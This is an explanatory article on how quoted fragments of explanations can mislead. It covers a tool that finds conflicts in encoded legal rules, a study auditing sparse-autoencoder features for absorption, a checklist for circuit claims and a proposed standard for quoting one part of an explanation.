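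To test CUTECat, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 errors in the housing-benefit program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing a condition. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second on average. On the full rules for rented housing, it took 6 hours and 37 minutes to generate 186,390 cases and found one real conflict, which affects people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. One of Catala's designers had already found that conflict by hand. The public administrations he asked thought the situation was unlikely and did not say which rule should apply.

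CUTECat only partly supports calculations with dates and lists, so it can miss a conflict that depends on them. It can also generate households that don't exist. For example, some of the French cases combined an overseas territory with a housing zone that apparently contains none. Someone who knows the law has to rule these out.

CUTECat's main limitation for people who quote laws is that most misleading fragments involve no conflict between rules. Once lawyers have given the low-income rate precedence, CUTECat reports nothing, but "households with three or more children pay 15%" on its own still misleads large families with low incomes.

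The generated cases could still help an editor who wants to quote "the tax rate is 20%". The editor could look through them for households that get a different result, as three of the four do in the simplified tax. That fraction isn't a misreading share, because each case represents one path through the law, which may apply to a million households or to none. Goutagny and colleagues measured how many planted faults the tool found, how many cases it generated and how long it took, but they did not test whether the cases help lawyers or claimants understand the law.

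### Comparing neighbouring features

Most people look up SAE features one at a time. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search feature labels and has a page for each feature with its labels, their scores and texts that activate the feature. Absorption is hard to discover from such a page, because the page shows only texts that activate the feature and leaves out those that should activate it but don't.

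*DECODE*, a visual tool for experts who inspect SAE features, takes its data from Neuronpedia but starts by comparing features in pairs. Its developers applied it to all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they collected 20 texts that activate it to varying degrees, along with labels from three language models. Each label has three scores for how well it distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. An auditor then works through three stages.

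1. The auditor looks at pairs of features whose directions are similar and compares the texts that activate them. If two features divide a concept at an arbitrary point, the auditor marks the pair as incoherent splitting.
2. For the remaining features, the auditor looks for a pattern in the texts and checks whether the labels describe it.
3. If they don't, the auditor decides what went wrong. The labels may have missed a pattern in the spelling or in the context, or the feature may have no coherent pattern at all, which the developers call noisy activation.

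Nobody could inspect every feature by hand, so the auditor judges a few dozen at each stage. A classifier trained on those judgments sorts the rest.

The first stage can reveal that one feature skips a word covered by another. Feature 13143 is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 is active only on "state". Both labels were accurate, but an expert had to read the two sets of texts side by side to recognise that feature 13143 seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", much as the feature for words that start with S skips "short".

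Three interpretability experts each completed all three stages in about two hours, after a half-hour tutorial. They marked 57, 18 and 42 features as incoherent splitting, well under 1% of the total. These low counts don't show that the problem is rare, because each expert's session caught only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splitting in a set of 233 reference judgments. The system also automatically clears any feature that has no neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, the default threshold. The feature for "short" has a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", so a search for similar features might not pair it with the S feature. Lowering the threshold would catch more such pairs but give auditors more pairs to read.

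The developers also compared the experts with a simple automatic method that sorts features by fixed cut-offs. They scored each result with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible verdicts.

| Who or what sorted the features | Macro-F1 on the reference set |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs | 0.36 |
| One expert and a classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, counting only features judged by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
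| The classifier, counting only features it sorted | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' judgments were much better than the classifier's. The combined score of 0.62 is less impressive than it looks, because the reference set contains only features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so the score doesn't measure performance on the roughly 16,000 others.

Experts and cut-offs also made different mistakes. The cut-offs caught 77% of the incoherent splitting, probably with many false alarms. They caught only 10% of the noisy features, compared with 67% to 87% for the experts, and most of the noisy features they missed had labels that passed. An auditor could therefore use cut-offs to choose which pairs to read and have people judge whether a feature has any coherent pattern.

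One of the system's developers made the reference judgments with help from Claude Opus 4.8, using the same evidence that the experts saw, so the judgments are not an independent standard. The developers also had no comparison group that used one-feature pages, so nobody knows how many misreadings the side-by-side view prevents.

The order in which auditors see the evidence may matter too. One expert read a summary of the labels before the texts. For a feature labelled "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert then looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the verdict. The same thing happened with two other features. The two experts who read the texts first didn't reverse any verdicts this way, so the developers recommend hiding the labels until the auditor has formed an opinion. This is weak evidence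 because it comes from only three people, but following the advice takes little effort.

Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responds. This would be a more direct way to find gaps, because an auditor could test "state" or "short" without first finding the neighbouring feature that responds to it instead. Some SAE designs reduce absorption, but people who work with existing SAEs still have to check for it.

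### A checklist for circuits

An auditor reading about a circuit needs to know whether other components could do the same job. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared guidelines for checking such claims. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

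An appendix to their paper contains a ten-item checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task. A language model reads the written explanation and ticks an item only if the text contains clear evidence for it. Eight of the items cover whether:

- the researchers claim that the circuit is minimal;
- the circuit is small;
- it is sufficient for the task;
- its parts are necessary;
- it works on new data;
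- the examples are more than a hand-picked selection;
- interventions support the claim;
- the method fails on controls, such as random models, as it should.

The other two items are about alternatives. One is whether the researchers repeated the search from different random starting points. The other is whether they tried removing each component when two seemed equally dispensable. These items are the most useful for someone who sees only the finished diagram, because it may show just one of two interchangeable heads. The item on necessary parts doesn't help here, because once the search has removed one head, the other looks indispensable.

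Lan and colleagues demonstrate the checklist on one toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit. The explanation passed the first eight items and failed the two about alternatives. They don't measure how often the language model marks the items correctly, or whether readers of the results draw better conclusions.

A tick also means only that the explanation reports some evidence, which may be poor. The same paper describes an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes checks of its data, prompts and reproducibility, but it measures success by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several components that looked important have little effect or a negative one. Lan and colleagues therefore warn against treating any checklist as proof that a study is correct.

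Their wider guidelines give similar advice about other fragments. Anyone who says that a feature represents a concept should measure how many cases of the concept the feature misses, and anyone who says that a pathway explains a behaviour should ablate several combinations of components.

### A standard for quoting a fragment

The evidence on rules, circuits and features suggests a short standard for anyone who quotes one part of an explanation, but nobody has tested whether the standard reduces misreading.

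1. Say what the fragment belongs to and where it comes from, such as "rule 3 of 7, applied in order" or "one of 26 heads in this circuit".
2. Put whatever can override or replace the fragment right next to it. For a rule, this is the effective condition, or the precedence method if the condition is too long. For a circuit component, it is any known backup. For a feature, it is any neighbour that is active where the feature has a gap.
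3. Give the misreading share and the population it applies to. For a feature label, this is the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature is inactive. For a circuit component, give the effect of ablating it alone and together with its backups.
4. For anything found by experiment, name the model, the task and the type of intervention, and say what else was left intact.
5. Name a tempting conclusion that the fragment doesn't support, because readers seldom notice by themselves that information is missing.

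For the diabetes rule, with the same hypothetical patients as before, a quotation that meets the standard could read:

> This is rule 3 of 7, and the rules are applied in order. If BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60, the diagnosis is diabetes. The rule excludes patients with a recorded risk of depression and smokers with a respiratory illness. Of the 1,000 patients on file who match, rules 1 and 2 give 400 a different diagnosis. Patients who don't match this rule can still get a diabetes diagnosis from later rules.

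For the S feature in Gemma-2-2B, it could read:

> Feature 6510, one of about 16,000 in this SAE, is active on most words that start with S. It is inactive on "short", where feature 1085 encodes the first letter. Other words may have similar gaps, so the model may still represent the letter S when this feature is inactive.

The second example gives no misreading share. If nobody has measured it for those texts, the quotation should mark it as unknown.
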